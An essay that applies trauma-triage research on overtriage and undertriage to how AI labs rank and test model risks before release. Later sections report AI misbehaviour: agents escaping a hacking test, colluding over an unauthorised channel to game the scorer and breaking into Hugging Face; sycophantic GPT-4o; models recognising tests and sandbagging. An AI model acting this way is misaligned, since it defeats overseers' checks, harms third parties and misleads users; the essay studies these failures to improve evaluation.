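Frykberg and Tepas began the argument with their 1988 review of 220 bombings. Mean overtriage was 59%. Critical mortality, the death rate among critically injured people who survived the incident itself, was 12.4%. In the major incidents, the two rose together along a nearly straight line, and differences in overtriage accounted statistically for about 85% of the variation in critical mortality (r² = 0.845).

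Critical mortality, the death rate among critically injured survivors, is more informative here than the death rate among all survivors. After the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 7 of the 112 survivors (6%) later died. All seven were among the 19 who were critically injured, so critical mortality was 37%. The overall rate was lower mostly because so many survivors had only light injuries.

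The proposed explanation is that people with minor injuries all reach hospital at once, filling beds and occupying surgeons, so staff find the few critical patients too late. In 2002, Frykberg published figures for ten bombings or groups of bombings, two of them more recent than the original review.

| Bombing | Overtriage | Critically injured | Later deaths among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guildford pubs, 1974 | 8% | 22 | 0 |
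| Craigavon, 1970s | 20% | 113 | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 37% | 52 | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 47% | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 56% | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham pubs, 1974 | 57% | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 73% | 48 | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 75% | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 79% | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 80% | 19 | 7 (37%) |

Ten pairs of unrelated numbers would line up this well less than one time in 1,000. However, the line is based on only ten points and 37 deaths, so citing the 220 bombings in the original review makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Some of the points are also very uncertain. For example, one more death at Cu Chi would have raised its critical mortality from 33% to 67%.

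A third factor could also explain the correlation. Beirut and Cu Chi were remote, and Frykberg explains that responders there had to evacuate everyone over long distances, which both raised overtriage and delayed treatment. Six of the seven later deaths in Beirut were among people rescued and treated more than six hours after the blast. But remoteness can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation coefficient falls only from 0.92 to 0.90 without those two bombings.

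How researchers count critical patients may matter more. Suppose 40 people go to hospital after a bombing and four of them die. If researchers class ten of the 40 as critically injured, overtriage is 75% and critical mortality is 40%. If they use a looser definition and class 20 as critical, overtriage falls to 50% and critical mortality to 20%, although every patient got the same care. Differences in how strictly doctors defined a critical injury could therefore make critical mortality rise with overtriage even if crowding had no effect. The standard injury severity score dates from 1974, so the doctors who first described the earliest of these bombings could not have used it.

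Finally, the overtriage figures seem mostly to measure who was admitted to hospital. In Oklahoma City, for example, the 52 critical patients and the 31 whom Frykberg counts as overtriaged add up to the 83 people admitted. Someone with a broken arm can be admitted without delaying anyone's surgery. Overtriage and death were correlated across the ten bombings, but this is weak evidence that less overtriage would have saved anyone.

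### London in 2005 and 2017

The London bombings of 7 July 2005 injured or killed 775 people. Fifty-three died at the scene and three died later. Responders sent 55 people to hospital as priority cases, and 20 people were critically injured, which implies overtriage of 64% if all 20 were among the 55. Critical mortality was 15%. Doctors who later reviewed the records concluded that this rate seemed unrelated to overtriage, and credited fast, expert management of the incident.

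A straight line fitted to Frykberg's ten points would predict critical mortality of about 24% at London's level of overtriage, or roughly five deaths instead of the three that occurred. But if each critical patient had a 24% chance of dying, three or fewer deaths would happen about a quarter of the time. London is therefore a reason to doubt the line, but it had too few critical patients to refute it.

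The Royal London Hospital's experience shows more about how a hospital copes. It received 194 of the casualties, 27 of them seriously injured, and its resuscitation room was full within 15 minutes. Staff kept space available by sorting patients repeatedly, ordering few tests and moving people quickly to surgery or intensive care. After the 2017 London Bridge attack, ambulance crews spread 36 patients over five hospitals. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, describes the result as several smaller incidents, each well within the receiving hospital's capacity.

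Who does the sorting may also matter. At the 2005 sites where advanced medical teams did the first sort, overtriage was 33%. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* reports a similar difference at a Norwegian hospital: overtriage was 35% and undertriage 2% for patients who arrived with an anaesthetist, compared with 66% and 17% for those who arrived with paramedics. The anaesthetists' patients were much more badly injured on average, which by itself would lower overtriage. The figures still suggest that a more skilled person can reduce both errors at once, whereas changing the cut-off usually reduces one and increases the other.

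### What the simulations add

Real disasters are too few and too different from one another to separate the effect of overtriage from other factors, so researchers have used computer models. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) simulated critical and non-critical patients competing for trauma bays and operating rooms, with critical patients more likely to die the longer they waited. In the simulations, higher overtriage could accompany higher mortality, lower mortality or a mixture of the two, depending on why overtriage was higher.

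Overtriage can rise in different situations, and a single overtriage rate isn't enough to tell them apart. If a bombing causes more minor injuries, the same sorting rule produces more false alarms, the queue grows, and more critical patients die. If it causes fewer critical injuries, overtriage also rises because a larger share of the alarms are false, but each critical patient has a better chance because fewer are competing for treatment. And if responders lower their threshold for treating a patient as critical, they create more false alarms but also rescue people they would otherwise have missed.

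In every scenario, the ratio of critical patients to available treatment units affected critical mortality more than the level of overtriage did. Hupert and colleagues proposed using that ratio to judge how well a trauma system responds.

Frykberg and three other surgeons disagreed in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says "Yes"* (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008). They objected that the model had patients arriving in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens, and tied each trauma bay to an operating room, although few critical patients need surgery. The model also sorted each patient only once, while real hospitals re-sort patients at each stage and catch some mistakes. Yet they acknowledged that overtriage had done less harm in recent urban disasters than in earlier or rural ones, though they could not explain why.

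The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hupert and colleagues replied that their model did show overtriage raising mortality when there were more non-critical casualties, but that the size of the effect depended on the number of critical patients per treatment bay. Both sides thus accept that overtriage can kill once a hospital is overloaded, but they disagree about how much sorting accuracy matters compared with capacity.

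*How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* (Hirshberg, Scott and colleagues, 2005) simulated an American trauma centre using data on 223 patients from Israeli bombings. With the staff and rooms immediately available, the centre could give full care to 4.6 critical patients an hour. False alarms, or overtriage, reduced this to 3.8 an hour at a rate of 50% and to 2.7 at a rate of 75%.

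These losses are smaller than they would have been if false alarms had needed as much care as critical patients. At 50% overtriage, there is one false alarm for each critical patient, so capacity would have halved. Assuming no overtriage in the original 4.6, the published figures imply that a false alarm used between a fifth and a quarter as much capacity as a critical patient, presumably because the trauma team soon discovers that these patients are not badly hurt and moves on.

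### The price when nobody is waiting

Where capacity is plentiful, the main cost of overtriage is money. *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013) followed 301,214 injured people whom ambulances took to 122 hospitals in seven regions of the western United States. Under national guidelines, 248,342 of them were at low risk, but 34% of these still went to major trauma centres. For a patient with minor injuries, care at a top-level centre cost $4,833 more than at an ordinary hospital, after adjustment for differences between patients. Sending all the low-risk patients to ordinary hospitals could have saved up to $136.7 million a year, or about 40% of what the regions spent on acute injury care. Redirecting half of them would have saved about $67 million.

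The guidelines had correctly ranked nearly all of these patients low, so these were not false alarms in the usual sense. The patients went to a trauma centre largely because they asked to or because it was nearby. A better sorting rule would have saved little of this money, because the problem was that people did not act on the ranking.

The estimate is also an upper limit. It assumes that ordinary hospitals had room for the extra patients and that only seriously injured people benefit from a trauma centre. About 2% of the low-risk group, or 5,173 people, turned out to be seriously injured. The calculation includes the cost of transferring these patients later, but Newgard and colleagues did not study their health outcomes.

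### Four slots before a release

The medical evidence suggests that evaluators should worry about overtriage mainly when their urgent list has more risks than they can fully evaluate. Suppose a team has time for four full evaluations before a release, and three of the model's risks are serious. If its urgent list has four risks, including the three serious ones, the team tests them all and the false alarm does no harm. If the list has 12 risks, including the same three, and the team tests them in random order, each has a 4 in 12 chance of being tested, so the team finds only one serious risk on average.

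| Risks ranked urgent | Overtriage | Serious risks tested, on average | Chance of testing none of the three |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 8 | 63% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 12 | 75% | 1 | 25% |

In every row, the screen flags all three serious risks, so its undertriage is zero. But with 12 risks on the list, an average of two serious ones will still be untested when the model is released. A list of four that left out one serious risk would do better, because the team would test the other two. An evaluator who judged screens only by their sensitivity would still choose the list of 12.

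Most of the loss comes from testing the 12 risks in random order. If the team ranked them well and began at the top, the false alarms at the bottom would not take up any of its four slots. A second, slightly slower sort may have a similar effect. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* (2010), a computer model of an emergency department with five trauma teams, found that sorting patients twice with 80% accuracy kept the teams from being overwhelmed for about as long as sorting them once with perfect accuracy. If evaluators sorted the 12 risks again with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and used their four slots on those still rated urgent, they would test an average of about 2.2 serious risks instead of one. This assumes that the second sort does not repeat the mistakes of the first, as it might if the same people used similar tests.

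A second look at the urgent list takes skilled people away from full evaluations. Frykberg describes an earlier simulation in which cutting overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes, and takes this to mean that the most experienced doctors may be more useful treating patients than sorting them. Similarly, if an evaluation team has one good virologist and the urgent list is only a little too long, the virologist should probably run tests rather than recheck the list.

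A trauma team can often clear a false alarm quickly, but an AI evaluator can't declare a model harmless after a few failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability, because a better attempt might have succeeded. A false alarm may therefore take longer to resolve than a real danger, which a single convincing success can demonstrate. If each false alarm took the full 15 evaluator-days, the list of 12 would need 180. If evaluators could dismiss each false alarm in three days, the list would need only 72.

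Unlike a doctor treating a haemorrhage, however, a lab can give itself more time by postponing the release. If it is willing to wait, a long urgent list delays the release rather than leaving risks untested. The lab can also restrict who gets the model while testing continues. The calculation above applies only when the model will be released on a fixed date whether or not the tests are finished.

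A full queue may also harm cases that nobody ranked urgent. Smith (2019), in *Does Crowding Increase Mortality In Low-Acuity Discharged Patients?*, summarises a study of more than 700,000 emergency department visits by less urgent patients who were sent home. Only 0.09% died within ten days, but the odds of death were markedly higher for patients who arrived when the department was crowded. This evidence is indirect, because crowding has many causes besides overtriage. Still, an evaluation team with 12 urgent risks would plausibly drop its checks on the low-ranked ones first.

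### Is AI evaluation crowded?

Nobody appears to have measured how much evaluation time AI labs or outside evaluators lose to false alarms. Some evaluation time seems to go to tests that can provide little new information, and there is some evidence that labs drop such tests.

The most likely source of overtriage is a screening test on which every new model scores high. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and it can no longer tell them apart. gentic.news' *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes an analysis of 60 benchmarks from AI developers' technical reports, which found that 48% were saturated. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A saturated ability test can't identify any new model as low-risk, so each one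 needs a slower and more expensive check. In early 2025, models were outgrowing two biology question sets that labs used, and evaluators had to rely more on experts probing the model by hand, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

In the earlier example with 100 evaluator-days, if all the screens had become saturated and flagged all 12 risks, the team's five full evaluations would have covered an average of 1.25 serious risks instead of about 2.2.

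Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows in unusual detail which tests a lab keeps. Anthropic was already treating its recent models as able to help people make known biological weapons and had protections in place, but it still ran three automated tests of that ability. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold for that ability, as it had already assumed.

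In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically and plans to retire the test, but reported the result "for completeness". In a separate test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated and its targets were simulated people.

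These tests look like poor uses of time if judged by whether their results could change a decision. But repeating existing automated tests takes little skilled labour, and a sudden change in the scores might have been worth knowing about. The work that needed more skilled labour was better directed, because it also addressed a question that was still open. Expert red-teaming and an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists for 16 hours helped Anthropic judge whether the model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon.

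Anthropic also skipped its older automated tests of AI research ability on this model, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them and the results no longer much influenced its decisions. It may also omit trials with human participants for models that are not at the frontier, when the results are unlikely to change its assessment. These are sensible responses to overtriage, provided the lab is right about which models are at the frontier.

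The 25 days OpenAI spent confirming its suspicion that Astra had Critical cyber ability are harder to judge. The work was worthwhile if a lower verdict would have allowed a wider release, but if the company would have applied the same safeguards either way, much of it went to a risk the company had already acknowledged. The length of the investigation doesn't show which was the case.

Release dates do cut evaluations short, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that less important tests used up the time. A team can run out of time even if it chose every test well, just as a hospital can run out of operating theatres even if every patient it ranked as urgent needed surgery.

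To tell whether overtriage is doing harm, a lab would need to record which risks it ranked urgent for each release, how many evaluator-days each one took, whether the result could still have changed a decision, and which urgent risks were still untested on release day. If serious risks were still untested while evaluators finished tests that could not have changed a decision, overtriage was doing harm.

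## The cost of ranking a serious risk too low

Unlike overtriage, which does most of its harm in crowded hospitals, undertriage can kill a patient even when the hospital is quiet, because nobody calls the surgeon who could have stopped the bleeding. Researchers have found it hard to estimate how many deaths undertriage causes. They know more about which patients ambulance crews tend to miss, and that is probably more useful to AI evaluators.

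### Deaths among missed patients

Researchers cannot ethically send badly injured people to the wrong hospital at random, so studies of undertriage compare patients whom crews ranked too low with patients whom they ranked correctly. These studies try to adjust for other differences between the groups.

*Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* covers 1,143 children in the northern French Alps, where only one of 14 hospitals was a top-level children's trauma centre. Of the 547 children who turned out to need specialised care, 33% were missed, meaning they first went to another hospital. The researchers used age, vital signs and injury severity to estimate each child's chance of being missed. When they paired each missed child with a correctly ranked child who had about the same chance, the missed children were more likely to die within 24 hours, by 3.1 percentage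 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.4). When they instead made the two groups more alike by giving more weight to children whose ranking was unlikely given that estimate, the difference was 6.0 points (1.3 to 10.7).

Only 19 children in the study died within 24 hours, so a few deaths could change these estimates substantially. About 180 children were missed, and the higher estimate of 6.0 points would mean roughly 11 extra deaths among them. When two of the researchers reviewed all 25 deaths in hospital, they considered only three preventable. The higher estimate therefore looks too high, even though worse care can make a death more likely without making it clearly preventable. The researchers also had to fill in many missing vital signs statistically, including blood pressure before arrival at hospital for 37% of the children.

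In *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, a study from Oslo, 19% of missed patients died within 30 days, compared with 16% of those who got a trauma team. That difference could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for injury severity, the missed patients' odds of death were 2.34 times those of the others. But this figure is not adjusted for age, and 34% of the missed patients were over 70, compared with 7% of the others. Older people are more likely to die of the same injury, so the true effect is probably smaller.

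*Right patient to the right place* (Choi, Huh and colleagues, 2025) matched patients on age as well as severity. Among 484 matched pairs in South Korea, 20% of the missed patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of those who went directly to the trauma centre. The groups still differed in other ways. Of the missed patients, 25% had fallen at ground level, compared with only 3% of the others. More of the missed patients also had cancer or a history of stroke or similar disease, which may have contributed to some of their deaths.

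Confounding can also make undertriage look beneficial. van Ameijden, Boele van Hensbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?*, studied 10,899 severely injured Dutch people aged 70 or over. At major trauma centres, 33% died in hospital, compared with 23% at smaller hospitals. The likely reason is that crews had recognised the worst injuries and taken those patients to the major centres. In all, 28% of patients at major centres arrived in a coma, compared with about 8% at smaller hospitals.

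Some comparisons also leave out the patients whom undertriage harmed most. Suppose 100 undertriaged patients go to smaller hospitals. Ten die there, and the hospitals transfer the other 90 to a trauma centre, where 18 more die. A study of only the trauma centre's patients would put mortality at 20%, but mortality among all 100 was 28%. *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients* suggests that transfer helps, but only patients who survive long enough to be transferred can benefit.

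Published estimates therefore vary widely. The French paper cites an American study in which severely injured patients had 3.8 times the odds of death if they first went to a non-specialist hospital. By contrast, *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* reports only a few missed patients, none of whom died. Undertriage probably raises mortality, since the French and Korean studies both found this after adjusting for age and severity, but nobody can give one figure that applies everywhere.

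The evidence that under-triage causes harm is weakest for older people, the group that crews miss most often. *Association of Trauma Center Designation With Postdischarge Survival Among Older Adults* describes an earlier national study in which trauma centres reduced one-year mortality by 40% among patients under 55 but made no difference to older ones. Alshibani, Alharbi and Conroy (2021), in *Under-triage of older trauma patients in prehospital care*, reviewed 23 studies and concluded that the benefit for older people was still uncertain. *Undertriage in geriatric trauma* notes that some older patients have other serious illnesses or have asked doctors not to attempt intensive treatment. Missing a patient does harm only to the extent that the trauma team could have helped. Likewise, missing an AI risk matters most when a lab could have prevented the harm had it known.

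### Who gets missed

The table shows undertriage for several groups of seriously injured people. The English figures come from Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, and the Norwegian one from *Characteristics and demography of low energy fall injuries*. The American ones come from two studies in Alshibani and colleagues' review. The definitions differ between studies, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

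| Seriously injured patients | Undertriage |
|---|---:|
| England, under 16 | 19% |
| England, over 90 | 77% |
| First American study, younger adults | 13% |
| First American study, older adults | 39% |
| Second American study, gunshot wounds | 5% |
| Second American study, falls | 94% |
| Norway, over 60, after a fall of less than 1 metre | 48% |

A fall in the kitchen can cause a fatal brain injury in an 85-year-old, even though it looks less dangerous than a car crash. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that of the 38 missed patients who died in 2023, 36 were over 64 and 37 had fallen from a low height. Such patients also made up 71% of all deaths in the registry, so the figures partly reflect who dies of injuries in Norway.

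Vital signs may not reveal the danger either. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* uses "pseudostability" for older patients who appear stable although they are badly hurt. In Oslo, 71% of the missed patients had a normal vital-signs score on reaching hospital, compared with 52% of those who got a trauma team. Severe head injuries can also be hard to recognise. More than half of the Dutch patients whom smaller hospitals transferred directly to a major centre had a very severe head injury, but fewer than one in ten were in a coma. *Prehospital undertriage of older injured patients in western Switzerland* found that older women who had hit their heads in a low fall and were still nearly or fully alert were particularly likely to be missed.

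Some injuries are hidden, but crews also don't always act on the signs they see. In another American study that Alshibani and colleagues reviewed, 583 older patients met the criteria for a trauma centre, but only 222 of them (38%) went to a higher-level one. A more sensitive rule would not have helped the other 361. Fuller and colleagues found that English crews often departed from their triage tools, which reduced false alarms. The crews' specificity rose from 92% for children to 98% for people over 90, while their sensitivity fell. The crews may have wanted stronger evidence before alerting a trauma centre about an older person, or older people may have shown fewer of the usual signs.

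### Paris, 13 November 2015

Most victims of the 2015 Paris attacks had gunshot or blast injuries rather than injuries from falls, but the serious cases that triage missed again followed a pattern. *Assessment of the Mass Casualty Triage* (James, Yordanov and colleagues, 2021) covers 337 people who reached hospital alive. Crews had sorted 262 of them into two groups, absolute emergencies and relative emergencies. Specialists later read the full medical records and decided which group each person belonged in.

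The crews ranked 35 of 96 absolute emergencies too low, an undertriage of 36%. They ranked 13 of the 74 people they called absolute emergencies too high, an overtriage of 18%. James and colleagues give 8% because they divide by the number of true relative emergencies. Eight of the 35 people ranked too low had a clearly severe injury, mostly a penetrating wound to the head, chest or abdomen. Ten of the 13 ranked too high had only minor or moderate injuries, mostly superficial wounds to the arms or legs.

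The numbers are small, but the explanation is plausible. A bullet can leave a small hole in the chest and cause heavy internal bleeding, while a long cut on the arm may bleed visibly and do little damage. *Pre-hospital management of mass casualty civilian shootings* describes both kinds of mismatch between how a wound looks and how serious it is. Park and colleagues note that triage tools before Ten Second Triage did not account for internal bleeding from torso wounds, although it was the leading cause of preventable death among victims of American mass shootings.

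Counting breaths and checking pulses might have caught some of the people the Paris crews missed. When James and colleagues applied START and two other tools to the records, all three missed fewer serious cases than the crews but raised more false alarms. Vital signs therefore carry some information about hidden injuries.

Seven of the 337 patients died, while a standard formula had predicted 11 deaths. James and colleagues detected no effect of the sorting errors on mortality, but with so few deaths they could easily have missed a moderate one.

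A triage rule based on visible signs tends to miss the same kind of patient repeatedly. An average can hide this, because a rule that misses 5% of gunshot wounds and 94% of falls may look merely mediocre overall. If AI screens behave the same way, an evaluator needs to know a screen's sensitivity for each kind of risk as well as its overall sensitivity.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI has no equivalent of a trauma registry, so the best evidence about missed risks comes from incidents that a company or an outside investigator has described in detail. One such incident began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also reinforced their anger and doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing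 the update three days later.

OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a risk. Its published rules for model behaviour prohibited it, and its staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o. But in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that none of its release tests specifically measured it. In practice, sycophancy ranked below every risk that did have a release test.

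The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the good test results, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

The users' approval was misleading, as a patient's normal pulse can be. People often enjoy flattery, so a model may get good ratings because it is sycophantic, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI also thought that training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The testers were closer to the truth, even though they had less data.

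Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm. The update was live for only a few days, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom were asking for advice about their health or relationships. OpenAI afterwards promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, which in effect ranked sycophancy as a more serious risk than before.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

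In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a separate summary, Greenblatt writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

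Cyberattack was one of the three risks OpenAI tracked, and the agents were taking a test of their ability to carry one out. The risk that a model would undermine the safeguards around it was on a secondary list, which did not require routine tests. OpenAI was therefore measuring how well the agents could hack while giving a lower rank to the possibility that they would hack without permission.

OpenAI had a warning some weeks earlier. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training cooperated to cheat after the company accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI noticed when their activity caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days agents had recreated their channel of communication. OpenAI had dealt with the direct causes of a visible problem, but the models' tendency to get around restrictions remained.

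OpenAI could also have detected the attack with the safeguards it already used on its public products. Its technical report states that these would have recognised the agents' conduct as unsafe. But OpenAI monitored its research only selectively, and evidently missed the agents in this test. This was also undertriage, since the company had ranked the need to monitor the test too low.

The attack compromised another company's systems, and Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events to find out what had happened. The harm occurred during an evaluation, before any decision about releasing the model. A screen that measures exposure by counting users would have rated an unreleased model's exposure as low. Evaluators should also ask what a model can reach during testing.

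Accounts of the agents' motive differ. CSIS, relying on OpenAI's early account, writes that they took test solutions to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. If so, other test results may also be suspect, because a model that works out what the scorer rewards may change its normal behaviour to score well. In a personal opinion on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

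### ChatGPT and mental health

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April, and they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Whatever the courts decide, the company's statements from that year show a weakness in how it had tested for this kind of harm.

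Suicide and self-harm were already part of OpenAI's routine safety tests. But *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on the day of the lawsuit, said ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. A model with this fault would pass any test made up of short exchanges.

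Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include only about 15 of them, too few to affect an average rating. Evaluators would have to look for these conversations deliberately, as trauma researchers have to look separately at older people who fall.

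OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. In May, it had said in its account of the GPT-4o update that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had therefore identified this risk and been studying it for at least five months before it announced a routine test.

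### Low rank, missing entry or poor test

OpenAI ranked sycophancy and emotional reliance too low. It knew about both and could have built tests for them earlier, so ranking them higher could have helped. It already ranked suicide high enough to test for it routinely, and the fault there seems to have been in the tests or the safeguards. Ranking suicide even higher would have achieved little unless evaluators also tried much longer conversations.

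An unlisted risk is harder to find in these records. The nearest example is cooperation among hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, which matches none of the five research categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework. Similarly, if a triage protocol has no question about torso wounds, a responder can follow it perfectly and still leave a stabbed man waiting. Ranking the answers more carefully would not fix that omission. The remedy is to search more widely for risks before ranking them.

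Some of the evidence also points to a fourth problem, in which an organisation doesn't act on a warning. The GPT-4o testers raised concerns before the release, and the outage should have served as a warning before the break-in. Similarly, American crews took most of the older patients who met the trauma criteria to lower-level hospitals. In such cases, changing who can stop a release or a test makes more sense than adding another screening step.

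Before each of the three incidents, the company had named something close to the danger. This might mean that labs list risks reasonably well but are worse at ranking and testing them. But three incidents are a small sample, and all of them happened at OpenAI, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its mistakes. A company may also find it easier to explain an incident when it already has a name for the risk. The number of risks that labs have missed without an incident is unknown, and estimating it would take a separate audit.

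### Why test results are lower bounds

A failed test shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and time evaluators gave it, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, unless the model cheats. A model that cheats can score above its actual ability, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a low score. CSIS notes that results vary substantially with prompts, tools, the software around the model, the time allowed and the user's expertise. An outside evaluator may have three days with a model before its release, while criminals may have months to experiment with it afterward.

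Evaluators who can train the model can close part of this gap. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. But most outside evaluators can only send a model prompts, so they can't use this method unless the lab gives them deeper access or does the training for them.

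Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. By early 2026, this ability was interfering with actual evaluations. Apollo Research would have needed further experiments to assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often said it was being tested.

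A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem if it behaves differently in real use. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and the model then behaved worse in some tests (*System Card*, 2025). Its good behaviour had partly depended on believing it was being tested, so the original results made it look somewhat safer than it was.

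The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo gave models an arithmetic test and documents to read. When the documents said that a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's mathematical ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but the situation was artificial and the model is now old, so the result can't be used to estimate how often current models do it.

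Even specialists who are looking for sandbagging find it difficult to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

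For triage, these problems differ mainly in how many tests they affect. A badly chosen prompt may spoil only one test, but a model that recognises tests or deliberately underperforms could lower its results for several risks at once. Two reassuring tests would then be little better evidence than one.

The earlier example with 100 evaluator-days assumed that a full evaluation always detects serious risks. If it detected only 80% of them, the team would still test an average of 2.2 serious risks but would identify only about 1.8. The risks it wrongly cleared would also be less likely to be reviewed again, because the records would show that experts had tested them in depth.

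A risk that a full evaluation has cleared may be more likely to be serious than one that never got a full evaluation. In that example, risks flagged by the screen had a 50% chance of being serious. If a full evaluation misses 20% of serious risks and never raises a false alarm, a flagged risk that it clears still has a 17% chance of being serious, compared with 10% for a risk that the screen never flagged. The full evaluation would have to catch about 89% of serious risks to bring that 17% down to 10%. Until evaluators have evidence that their tests are that good, a severe risk that has passed a full evaluation belongs under "watch", not "no test needed".

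## Where to set the cut-off for a full evaluation

Every screen needs a cut-off for how worrying a result must be before a risk gets a full evaluation. Choosing it means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each serious risk found. Medical researchers have a formula for this choice, and the best cut-off depends on how common serious cases are and how much harm a missed one does.

### Why moving the cut-off can't reduce both errors

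Suppose responders give each of 100 casualties a danger score and tag everyone above a cut-off as urgent. As in the first example of sorting errors, 20 of the 100 are critical. The middle row of the table repeats that example, and the other two rows show what might happen with a higher or lower cut-off.

| Cut-off | Tagged urgent | Critical among them | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
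| High | 15 | 10 | 50% | 33% |
| Middle | 30 | 15 | 25% | 50% |
| Low | 50 | 18 | 10% | 64% |

Lowering the cut-off adds people to the urgent group without removing any, so the number of false alarms can't fall. Overtriage also rises as long as people with lower scores are less likely to be critical.

As the cut-off falls, each extra critical patient found usually brings more false alarms. Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one adds two false alarms per extra patient found, and moving from the middle to the low one adds almost six. To reduce both false alarms and missed critical patients at once, responders need a different rule or better information.

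### The American College of Surgeons targets

The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for trauma centres, wants undertriage of no more than 5% and overtriage of no more than 35%. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines overtriage as the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom crews wrongly take to a trauma centre. The targets therefore amount to sensitivity of at least 95% and specificity of at least 65%.

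The 35% target is much easier to meet under this definition than it sounds. Suppose 31 of every 1,000 injured people are serious cases. A rule that barely met both targets would flag about 29 of them along with 339 of the 969 others, so 92% of the people it flagged would not be serious cases. To lower that figure to 35% without missing more serious cases, the rule would need a specificity of over 98%.

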